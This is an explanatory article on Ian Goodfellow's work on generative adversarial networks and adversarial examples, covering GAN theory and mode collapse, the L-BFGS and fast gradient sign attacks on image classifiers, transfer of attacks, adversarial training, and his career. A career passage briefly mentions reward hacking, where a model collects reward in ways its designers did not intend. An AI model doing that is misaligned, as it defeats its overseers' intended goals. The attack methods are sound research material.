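# Ian Goodfellow's Work on Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Examples, and How the Two Are Connected

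## What are the two ideas, and what was Goodfellow's part in each?

Ian Goodfellow is an American computer scientist known for two ideas about neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks that train against each other until one of them produces convincing new images or other data. The other is the adversarial example, an input (usually a picture) that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In 2014 Goodfellow was first author of a paper on each. He invented GANs, with a good deal of help from colleagues in Montreal. He was not the sole discoverer of adversarial examples, but he and six others wrote the paper that named them, and his own paper a year later offered an explanation and a fast way to make them.

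### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple curve to the units after it. In an interview with Conn (2017), *Transcript*, Goodfellow described each unit as responding to some pattern in its input, so that a long chain of units can respond to something as complicated as the face of a particular celebrity. The weights are the network's parameters, and they number from thousands in a small network to billions or more in a large one. Training, rather than a person, sets their values.

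A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote it as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, which maps the $m$ pixel values of an image to one of $k$ labels. A typical network produces a probability for every class, and the loss uses these probabilities to measure how wrong the network is. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

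Training lowers the loss, and the standard method is gradient descent. In the same interview, Goodfellow compared it to walking to the bottom of a valley by repeatedly finding the steepest way down from where you stand and taking a small step. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each quantity that could change. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Goodfellow traced the method to Augustin Cauchy in the 1840s. For a network with millions of weights, the hard part is finding the downhill direction, which backpropagation does with calculus. It starts from the loss and works back through the network, calculating how much a small change at each layer would have altered the result. Researchers first tested backpropagation properly in the 1980s.

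Ordinary training holds the input fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss would change if the weights changed. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed.

A toy case shows the difference. Take a classifier for images of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which computes the score

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

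and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let the weights be 2 and −1, and let a picture of a cat have the pixel values 0.5 and 0.8. The score is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the answer is "cat", narrowly.

The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the pair of pixel values, (0.5, 0.8). A training step that adds a tenth of this pair to the weights changes them to 2.05 and −0.92, which raises the picture's score to about 0.29, slightly further toward the right answer.

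The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is the pair of weights, (2, −1). Someone who wants the wrong answer keeps the weights fixed, lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The score falls to −0.1 and the answer becomes "dog".

In a real network the two gradients are harder to work out, but backpropagation computes both. Once the backward pass has computed the gradient for the first layer's weights, it needs only one more step to compute the gradient for the pixels.

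### The two ideas

The altered two-pixel cat is a simple adversarial example. A real image has many thousands of pixels, and the change to each can be too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong label $l$, so that $f(x+r)=l$, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They found such changes for every image they tried. One set of their pictures shows various objects, each beside a barely altered copy. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every copy an ostrich.

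Random noise does far less harm. When the same researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberately chosen changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero. The word "adversarial" fits because the harmful changes lie in a few directions that random noise almost never hits but an optimiser or an attacker can find quickly.

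The discovery also suggested a remedy, which is to make adversarial examples against a network during training and teach it to label them correctly. This is what "adversarial training" usually means.

A GAN, by contrast, is a way to train a generative model. A classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label, whereas a generative model should output new pictures that resemble its training data without copying them. Generative models lagged behind classifiers in 2014, and Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) noted in *Generative Adversarial Nets* that deep learning's most striking successes had so far come from models that label things. They proposed using a labelling network to train a generating one. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator receives both these samples and real data, and estimates the probability that each item is real. The two networks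 train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell samples from real data, and the generator learns to make the discriminator commit more errors. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, though in the interview with Conn, Goodfellow preferred to compare the discriminator to an art critic. If all goes well, the samples become so close to the real data that the discriminator can do no better than chance.

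GAN training needs both kinds of gradient. The discriminator is a two-class classifier and learns as any classifier does, from the gradient with respect to its own weights. Those weights stay fixed while the generator is updated. Backpropagation runs from the discriminator's output back to the input sample and calculates which small change to the sample would make the discriminator rate it more likely to be real. This is an input gradient, the same kind of quantity that an attacker uses against an image classifier. The attacker uses it to alter an image and keeps the result, whereas GAN training continues backpropagation into the generator, updates the generator's weights, and discards the sample.

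### Who did what

Szegedy and colleagues released their paper in December 2013. Its seven authors came from Google, New York University, Facebook and the University of Montreal, and Goodfellow, the only one from Montreal, is listed sixth. About half of the paper examines whether single units in a network carry meaning of their own. The rest reports the misclassified images, names them "adversarial examples", and describes a first trial of adversarial training. The researchers kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly refreshed it, and mixed it into the training data of a small digit classifier. Test error on ordinary digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights, and around 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. At this stage the researchers hoped to improve the classifier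 in general, more than to make it secure.

The GAN paper followed in June 2014, with Goodfellow as the first of eight authors, all at the Université de Montréal, two of them as visiting students. The paper does not list individual contributions, but Goodfellow described some of them in *Spotlight on our Alumni*, an interview with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that grew out of his old laboratory. He said that the idea came to him about two weeks before the deadline of the conference then called NIPS, and that his friends dropped everything to help. The group had to show that the method worked on several datasets (the paper uses handwritten digits, faces and small photographs) and prove that in principle it learns the right distribution. He also said that he turned to collaborators for expertise he lacked, such as Jean Pouget-Abadie, the second author, for game theory.

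By December 2014 Goodfellow was writing from Google. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) opens by crediting the previous year's paper with the discovery of adversarial examples. It adds an argument that they exist because networks behave largely linearly, and a method for making one from a single input gradient. The earlier method needed a slow optimisation for each image, which made adversarial training impractical.

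Short biographies tend to blur this division. Khipu's *Ian Goodfellow*, written while he was at Apple, credits him with "the first defenses against adversarial examples". The 2013 trial was already a defence of a sort, but he shares the credit for it with six others. The December 2014 paper also mentions two other groups that had started designing resistant models. The Kavli Institute for Brain and Mind more carefully describes him as the inventor of GANs and "an influential early researcher" on adversarial examples.

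Goodfellow describes his part in a similar way. He told Mila that he co-authored one of the first two papers to discover adversarial examples, which did so independently, and that he and Christian Szegedy co-invented adversarial training as a protection against them. The other paper is presumably the one by Battista Biggio and colleagues, also from 2013. It comes just before Szegedy's in a timeline that Goodfellow showed to a workshop on machine learning and security (*Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The timeline begins with work on fooling spam filters in 2004 and ends with his own 2014 paper, labelled "cheap, closed form attack". The label is modest, since it leaves out the paper's explanation and training method, but it is accurate about priority.

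| Paper | Date | Authors | Goodfellow's place | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intriguing properties of neural networks* | December 2013 | 7 | sixth | the name "adversarial examples"; a first trial of training on them |
| *Generative Adversarial Nets* | June 2014 | 8 | first | GANs |
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | December 2014 | 3 | first | the linear explanation; a fast attack; practical adversarial training |

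### Goodfellow's career

Goodfellow earned his first degrees at Stanford, where he worked on computer vision for a robot project with Andrew Ng. A friend there introduced him to deep learning. He did his doctorate in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who both co-authored the GAN paper.

His time at Google overlapped with his doctorate. He started there as a software engineering intern in 2013, according to 9to5Google's *Apple ML exec that left over in-person work policy joining Alphabet’s DeepMind* (2022), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. The first adversarial-example paper dates from the same year, but it gives his affiliation as Montreal. He later became a senior research scientist at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. In March 2016 he left for OpenAI, then a new research laboratory.

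He stayed about a year. In a public comment on his return to Google in early 2017, Goodfellow said he had enjoyed his time at OpenAI but left because his research had come to centre on adversarial examples and related subjects such as differential privacy (a way of limiting what a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data), and most of his collaborators on these were at Google. Back at Google Brain, he led a research group on adversarial machine learning, according to ITU's *Ian Goodfellow*. He also kept working on GANs, and ML Anthology's *Goodfellow, Ian* lists four of his papers at ICLR 2018, two about GANs and two about defending classifiers.

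Apple hired him in March 2019 as director of machine learning in its Special Projects Group, and he largely stopped publishing on either subject. He resigned in 2022 over the company's plan to bring staff back to the office. The Decoder's *Apple's office policy drives a leading AI researcher to Google's Deepmind* quotes an internal email in which he wrote that more flexibility would have been better for his team. He joined Alphabet's DeepMind the same year.

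His work there has had little to do with either idea. When Mila published its interview in April 2025, he was writing simulation code for the control of nuclear fusion reactors and doing some research on the factual accuracy of language models. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper on reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect reward in ways its designers did not intend.

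## How does a generative adversarial network work?

### Why generating data was hard in 2014

Many deep generative models of the time learned by maximum likelihood. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible input, and training adjusts its parameters to give the real examples as much probability as possible. The probabilities must add up to one, but Boltzmann machines, a leading family of models, give each input only a raw score. Turning that score into a probability means dividing it by the sum of the scores of all possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the sum has $2^{784}$ terms, or about $10^{236}$, which is too many for any computer to add up.

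Researchers avoided computing the sum by drawing samples from the model with a Markov chain, which starts from some image and repeatedly changes it at random, by rules that eventually produce a fair sample. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) explained that the chain can take very long to reach that point, that there is no clear test of whether it has, and that it becomes less efficient as the number of dimensions grows. The chain can also keep producing similar images for a long time, which researchers call poor mixing. In a reply to conference reviewers, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the estimates became too inaccurate in large models, so these methods had gained little from the graphics processors that were speeding up classifiers.

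Some other generative models compute exact probabilities but generate an image one pixel at a time, which is slow. WaveNet, a later speech model of this type, needed two minutes to produce one second of audio. Variational autoencoders, also new in 2014, are trained to maximize a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood itself, and the gap between the two can lead them to learn the wrong distribution.

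The generator in a GAN produces an image in a single pass, and everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator's gradient. Training needs backpropagation but no Markov chain. A trained GAN can produce any number of faces, but it does not directly compute the probability of a particular face, which made GANs hard to evaluate from the start.

### The game and the training algorithm

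Let $x$ be an item of data, $z$ the generator's random noise (a list of numbers), $G(z)$ the resulting sample, and $D(x)$ the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues defined the game by a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over real data in the first term and over random noise in the second. Both terms take the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, so $V$ is never above zero. The first term is close to zero when the discriminator gives real data a probability near 1, and the second is close to zero when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, $V$ is the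 ordinary loss of a two-class classifier.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of real items and an equal batch of noise, and turn the noise into samples.
2. Move the discriminator's weights a small step up the gradient of $V$.
3. Repeat these two steps $k$ times in all.
4. Draw fresh noise, keep the discriminator fixed, and move the generator's weights a small step down the gradient of $V$.

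In theory, the discriminator should reach its optimum before each generator step, but that would be far too slow, and the discriminator would overfit on a finite data set. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used one discriminator step per generator step ($k=1$), which requires the least computation and keeps the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. Two years later, Goodfellow still thought that one step for each network worked best in practice, though many others recommended more steps for one of them.

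In practice, the formula gives the generator almost no gradient when its samples are at their worst. Early samples look nothing like the data, so the discriminator soon rejects them with near certainty. Suppose $D(G(z)) = 0.01$. The discriminator gets this probability by passing a raw score through an S-shaped curve. The generator's gradient is scaled by the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to that score, which has size $D$, here 0.01.

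Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The slope then has size $1-D$, here 0.99, which is 99 times as large. For any one sample, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in size, as *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) states explicitly. With this change, the two networks no longer optimise a single shared quantity, so the proofs below concern the original version of the game. Goodfellow later called the new loss heuristic and said its only purpose was to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing.

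### What the generator minimises

Suppose first that the generator is fixed and the discriminator can be any function at all. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ be the probability densities of real data and of samples. Then

$$V = \int \left[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\right]dx$$

The part of the integral at each $x$ depends only on the value of $D$ at that $x$, so each value can be chosen separately. At one point, write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $d$ for $D(x)$. The expression $a\log d + b\log(1-d)$ has the derivative $a/d - b/(1-d)$, which is zero at $d = a/(a+b)$. The optimal discriminator is therefore

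$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains $D^*(x)$ with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, $x$ is drawn from the data, and if it lands tails, $x$ is drawn from the generator. $D^*(x)$ is the probability that the coin landed heads, given $x$.

The next step is to put $D^*$ back into $V$. Let $m = (p_{\text{data}}+p_g)/2$ be the equal mixture of the two distributions. Each logarithm now contains a fraction with $2m$ in the denominator, and taking out the factor of 2 from each leaves

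$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms above. It ranges from zero, when the distributions are identical, to $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. The lowest value the generator can reach against an optimal discriminator is therefore $-\log 4$, about −1.386, which it reaches only by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

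Suppose the data has two possible outcomes, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and an untrained generator produces each with probability 0.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Generator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal discriminator | 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 | 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 |

The value of the game is

$$V = 0.8\log 0.615 + 0.2\log 0.286 + 0.5\log 0.385 + 0.5\log 0.714 \approx -1.285$$

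This value of $V$ is 0.101 above the minimum, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.051. The discriminator rates A as more likely to be real than B, so the generator can lower $V$ by producing A more often. If the generator changes its probabilities to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and the discriminator adjusts, $V$ falls to −1.338. At 0.8 and 0.2, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for both outcomes, and $V$ is $2\log 0.5$, or −1.386.

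A real GAN of the 2014 design could not learn this distribution, because backpropagation into the generator requires outputs that can change smoothly. When a reviewer suggested generating sentences, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that discrete data would require extending the method.

### What the proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the optimum derived above if two conditions hold. The discriminator must reach its own optimum after every change to the generator, and each generator step must adjust the distribution $p_g$ directly, as if one could raise or lower the probability of every image separately. The maximised $V$ is then a convex function of $p_g$, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and small enough downhill steps reach that point.

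In practice, training adjusts the networks' weights, and $V$ is generally not convex as a function of those weights. A network of fixed size also cannot represent every distribution. One of the three NIPS reviewers objected that the convergence result "says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues agreed that the proof works over functions rather than the weights, but defended it as showing that the criterion is sensible. They argued that researchers accept other training criteria as consistent because the true distribution is the optimum, even though an optimiser may get stuck before reaching it.

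In June 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues wrote only that using a neural network "introduces multiple critical points in parameter space". In the proceedings version they were blunter, writing "so the proofs do not apply", and relied instead on the good performance of neural networks in practice. That is a large concession, but the theorem still has some value because it establishes that the game has the right target.

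Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that a better discriminator gave the generator worse guidance, the opposite of what would happen if the proof described real training. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator learned to separate generated samples from real data perfectly, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the samples looked remarkably good. Under the original cost, the generator's gradient collapsed, shrinking by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps in what they called the best case.

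Their explanation is that a generator that takes in 50 random numbers can reach only a thin surface, of at most 50 dimensions, within the 784-dimensional space of small digit images. Real images appear to lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces barely overlap, so a perfect discriminator exists and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$, however close together the surfaces are. Zhao gives a one-dimensional example, with all the data at 0 and all the samples at some other point $t$. The divergence is $\log 2$ whether $t$ is 0.001 or 1,000, so it has no slope to guide the samples toward the data.

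Maximising $\log D$ avoids the vanishing gradient but changes the objective. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the generator's gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$. The negative JSD term is odd because it pushes the two distributions apart. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* expresses a suspicion that this theorem is wrong, but the two-outcome example agrees with it, since both sides of the equation change at a rate of −0.767 as probability starts to move from B to A.

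In the frozen-generator experiments, the gradients of the $\log D$ cost grew large and noisy as the discriminator improved, and updates using them made the samples worse. Shortly before, Goodfellow had argued that the discriminator can safely overpower the generator as long as the cost does not vanish, and had recommended softer training labels if the gradients grew too large. The experiments are evidence against his claim that overpowering the generator is safe, although training a discriminator for thousands of steps against a frozen generator is an extreme case.

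GANs developed much later still fall short of the theorem's optimum. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, searched for the random input that would make a generator reproduce a given training image. For most training images they found no such input, and the closest output was realistic but clearly a different picture. A generator trained only on photographs of herons came about as close to reproducing many photographs of sports cars as it did to reproducing photographs of herons.

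### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on images from MNIST (handwritten digits), the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The discriminator used dropout and a type of unit called maxout, which Goodfellow had introduced the year before. Most of the networks connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. For CIFAR-10 the group also tried convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They published randomly drawn samples and put the nearest training image beside some of them, as evidence that the generator had not memorised the training data.

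Goodfellow and his colleagues measured the results with a Parzen window estimate. This method centres a small bell-shaped bump on each of a large set of samples from the generator, adds the bumps together to form a smooth density, and averages the logarithm of this density over real test images. A higher average is better.

| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
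| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN came first on digits and second on faces, where it trailed by 53, about the size of the combined standard error. There was no score for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the measure has "somewhat high variance" and works badly in high dimensions, but called it the best method they knew of. They did not claim that their samples were better than those of existing methods.

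Their caution was justified. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) scored real MNIST training images as if a model had produced them, and compared the result with the models' scores. The real images scored 243. A trivial model that stored 10,000 averaged digits and output them at random scored 313, so the measure rated it above real data. The comparison between the GAN and the other models may also have favoured the GAN. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) explains that the estimate tends to be too low for a model whose sampling procedure mixes badly. Deep belief networks and generative stochastic networks sample with Markov chains, whereas a GAN draws each sample independently.

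In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016), Wu, Burda and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with a far more accurate estimator. They found that the Parzen method's error was larger than the differences between models. With the new estimator, variational autoencoders scored several hundred nats (the unit of these scores) higher than GANs of the same size, although the Parzen method had rated them about equal. Samples were also an unreliable guide, since three GANs that produced similar-looking digits differed by almost 300 nats. The study did rule out the suspicion that the GANs were simply memorising their training data.

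The experiments did not impress the NIPS reviewers much. One recommended acceptance but called the paper "quite preliminary" and its experiments "pretty basic". Another thought the paper was not yet strong enough for the conference and asked how the method differed from predictability minimization, a technique from the 1990s. The third wanted results on more realistic tasks and said the training procedure "sounds hard to get right". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that recent papers on generative models at the leading conferences had used much the same data sets, and that their results on CIFAR-10 went further.

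### Mode collapse

"Generative Adversarial Nets" warns against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then turn too many different random inputs into the same output. Goodfellow and his colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", and researchers now call it mode collapse. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, roughly a common kind of item, such as the digit 7 among handwritten digits.

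The two-outcome example shows how it happens. The generator again starts at 0.5 and 0.5, and the discriminator starts at its optimum, 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B. The discriminator is then frozen while the generator trains as far as it will go. Because A always gets the higher rating, the generator ends up producing only A, and $V$ drops to −1.594. This is below the supposed minimum of −1.386 only because the discriminator is out of date. Once the discriminator catches up, it rates A at 0.444 and B at 1, since only real data now contains B. $V$ rises to −1.237, which is worse for the generator than at the start. If the generator then trains too long again, it switches entirely to B.

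Goodfellow illustrated mode collapse with pictures from an experiment by Metz and colleagues. The data were points in a plane that formed several separate clusters. The generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one. Goodfellow wrote that complete collapse is rare with images but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

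He suggested that the order of the two optimisations is to blame. The proof needs the generator to minimise a $V$ that the discriminator has already maximised. If the order is reversed, the generator's best course is to map every input to whichever single point the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Alternating small steps do not clearly favour either order, and in practice they often behave like the wrong one. (Unstable dynamics of this kind are a general problem of training two networks against each other.)

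Arjovsky and Bottou attribute the lack of variety in GAN samples to the cost function. The term $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$ in their theorem penalises implausible samples heavily but penalises leaving out part of the data very lightly, which would explain why GANs can produce good images with little variety. Goodfellow had already given two reasons to doubt that the divergence is the main cause. First, GANs with a cost that approximates maximum likelihood, which should spread them over all the data, still settle on a few modes. Second, minimising this KL term would still lead a model to cover as many modes as it has capacity for, whereas GANs often cover fewer. His evidence makes the training procedure the more likely cause, though the cost function could well make the problem worse.

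In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) distinguish two kinds of mode collapse. A generator can lose whole modes, or it can lose variety within a mode, so that many inputs give nearly the same output. The second kind is closer to the wording of the 2014 paper. In one test on data arranged in a ring, a standard stabilising technique brought the generator's recall, the share of the data within its range, to 0.948. Its samples still bunched together, however, and it scored only 0.372 on a stricter measure of how well they covered the ring. Adding a penalty for outputs that cannot be traced back to their own random input raised that score to 0.841. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes mode collapse as the central concern with GAN training.

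## What are adversarial examples, and how did Goodfellow explain them?

### Small changes that transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

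The length $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a smoother substitute:

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than $l$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them, and the researchers searched for a value that gave a small change but still produced the wrong label. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. The "box" is the permitted range of pixel values. On AlexNet the changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

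Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another that started from different random weights and was trained on different data, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into halves and training a separate network on each. They altered test digits to defeat the first network and gave them to the second, which misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size caused 2.4% errors. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel without altering their direction, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. Enlarged changes made for the second network caused 27% errors in the first. An attacker can therefore prepare adversarial examples on one network and use them against another.

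The group also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a small change in its input. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and their product is nearly 800,000, so they do not rule out a tiny change having a huge effect. The researchers pointed out that a large bound does not prove that such a change exists.

They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, so rare that a random test image is never one, yet so densely scattered that one lies next to every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier that gets the sign of every irrational number right and the sign of every rational number wrong. It would pass any test on randomly drawn real numbers, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to each of them. The comparison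 does not explain why a network would learn such a rule.

### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks are too linear. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a single linear unit, whose output is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of its $n$ inputs. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input $x$ gives

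$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Every input then pushes the output the same way. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the output shifts by

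$$w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The shift grows with the number of inputs, $n$, even though the budget stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.1 and the budget is 0.007, the shift is 0.007 × 0.1 × 150,528, or about 105. If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions of 0.0007 would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about $0.0007\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.27. The aligned change therefore produces a shift about 388 times as large as a random change of the same size. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the shift would be only about 28 times as large.

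The budget of 0.007 comes from the paper's best-known picture, a panda that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after the change. The budget corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to differences too small for the file to store.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them close to it because that makes them easier to train. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when its total is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that an attack designed for linear models would also work on deep ones. They replaced the weights in the argument above with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

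$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one pass of backpropagation per image, while L-BFGS needs many. The same attack, with a budget of 0.1, changed the classification of the two-pixel cat described earlier.

| Data | Classifier | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
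|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax (linear) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

If linearity is the cause, a strongly nonlinear model should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. FGSM gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They also tested classifiers on images of random noise. The maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of these images, and the RBF network did so for none of them. These results fit the linear explanation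 well, because the output of a linear unit keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data.

But the RBF network is a weak classifier, and every model the group made nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to attack. Averaging twelve maxout networks helped little, since FGSM still caused an error rate of 91.1%, and a generative model was vulnerable too.

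The linear explanation may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, one direction can work against many networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step along the FGSM direction, the network misclassified it over a long continuous stretch, rather than in the scattered pockets suggested by the comparison to rational numbers. They proposed that networks trained on the same task make the same mistakes because they all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data.

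To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference supports the proposal, but 54.3% is far above the 11% expected if the RBF network chose randomly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network must be partly linear as well. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so quite different classifiers confuse the same pairs.

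### The first practical adversarial training

Because FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every training step, always against the network's current weights. They mixed the loss on unaltered inputs with the loss on altered ones:

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \alpha J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

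They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which was their first guess, and saw no need to try other values.

With adversarial training, a maxout network that already used dropout improved from 0.94% to 0.84% error on unaltered MNIST digits, which is ten fewer mistakes on the test set of 10,000. The group then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial examples to decide when to stop training. Five runs averaged 0.782% error, whereas the large network without adversarial training overfitted and reached 1.14%. The 0.782% average was the best result reported for models that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though the difference from an earlier 0.79% was not statistically significant.

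The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of examples made against the original network, so the improvement held whether the attacker used the new network's gradient or the original's. The original network misclassified 40.9% of examples made against the new one.

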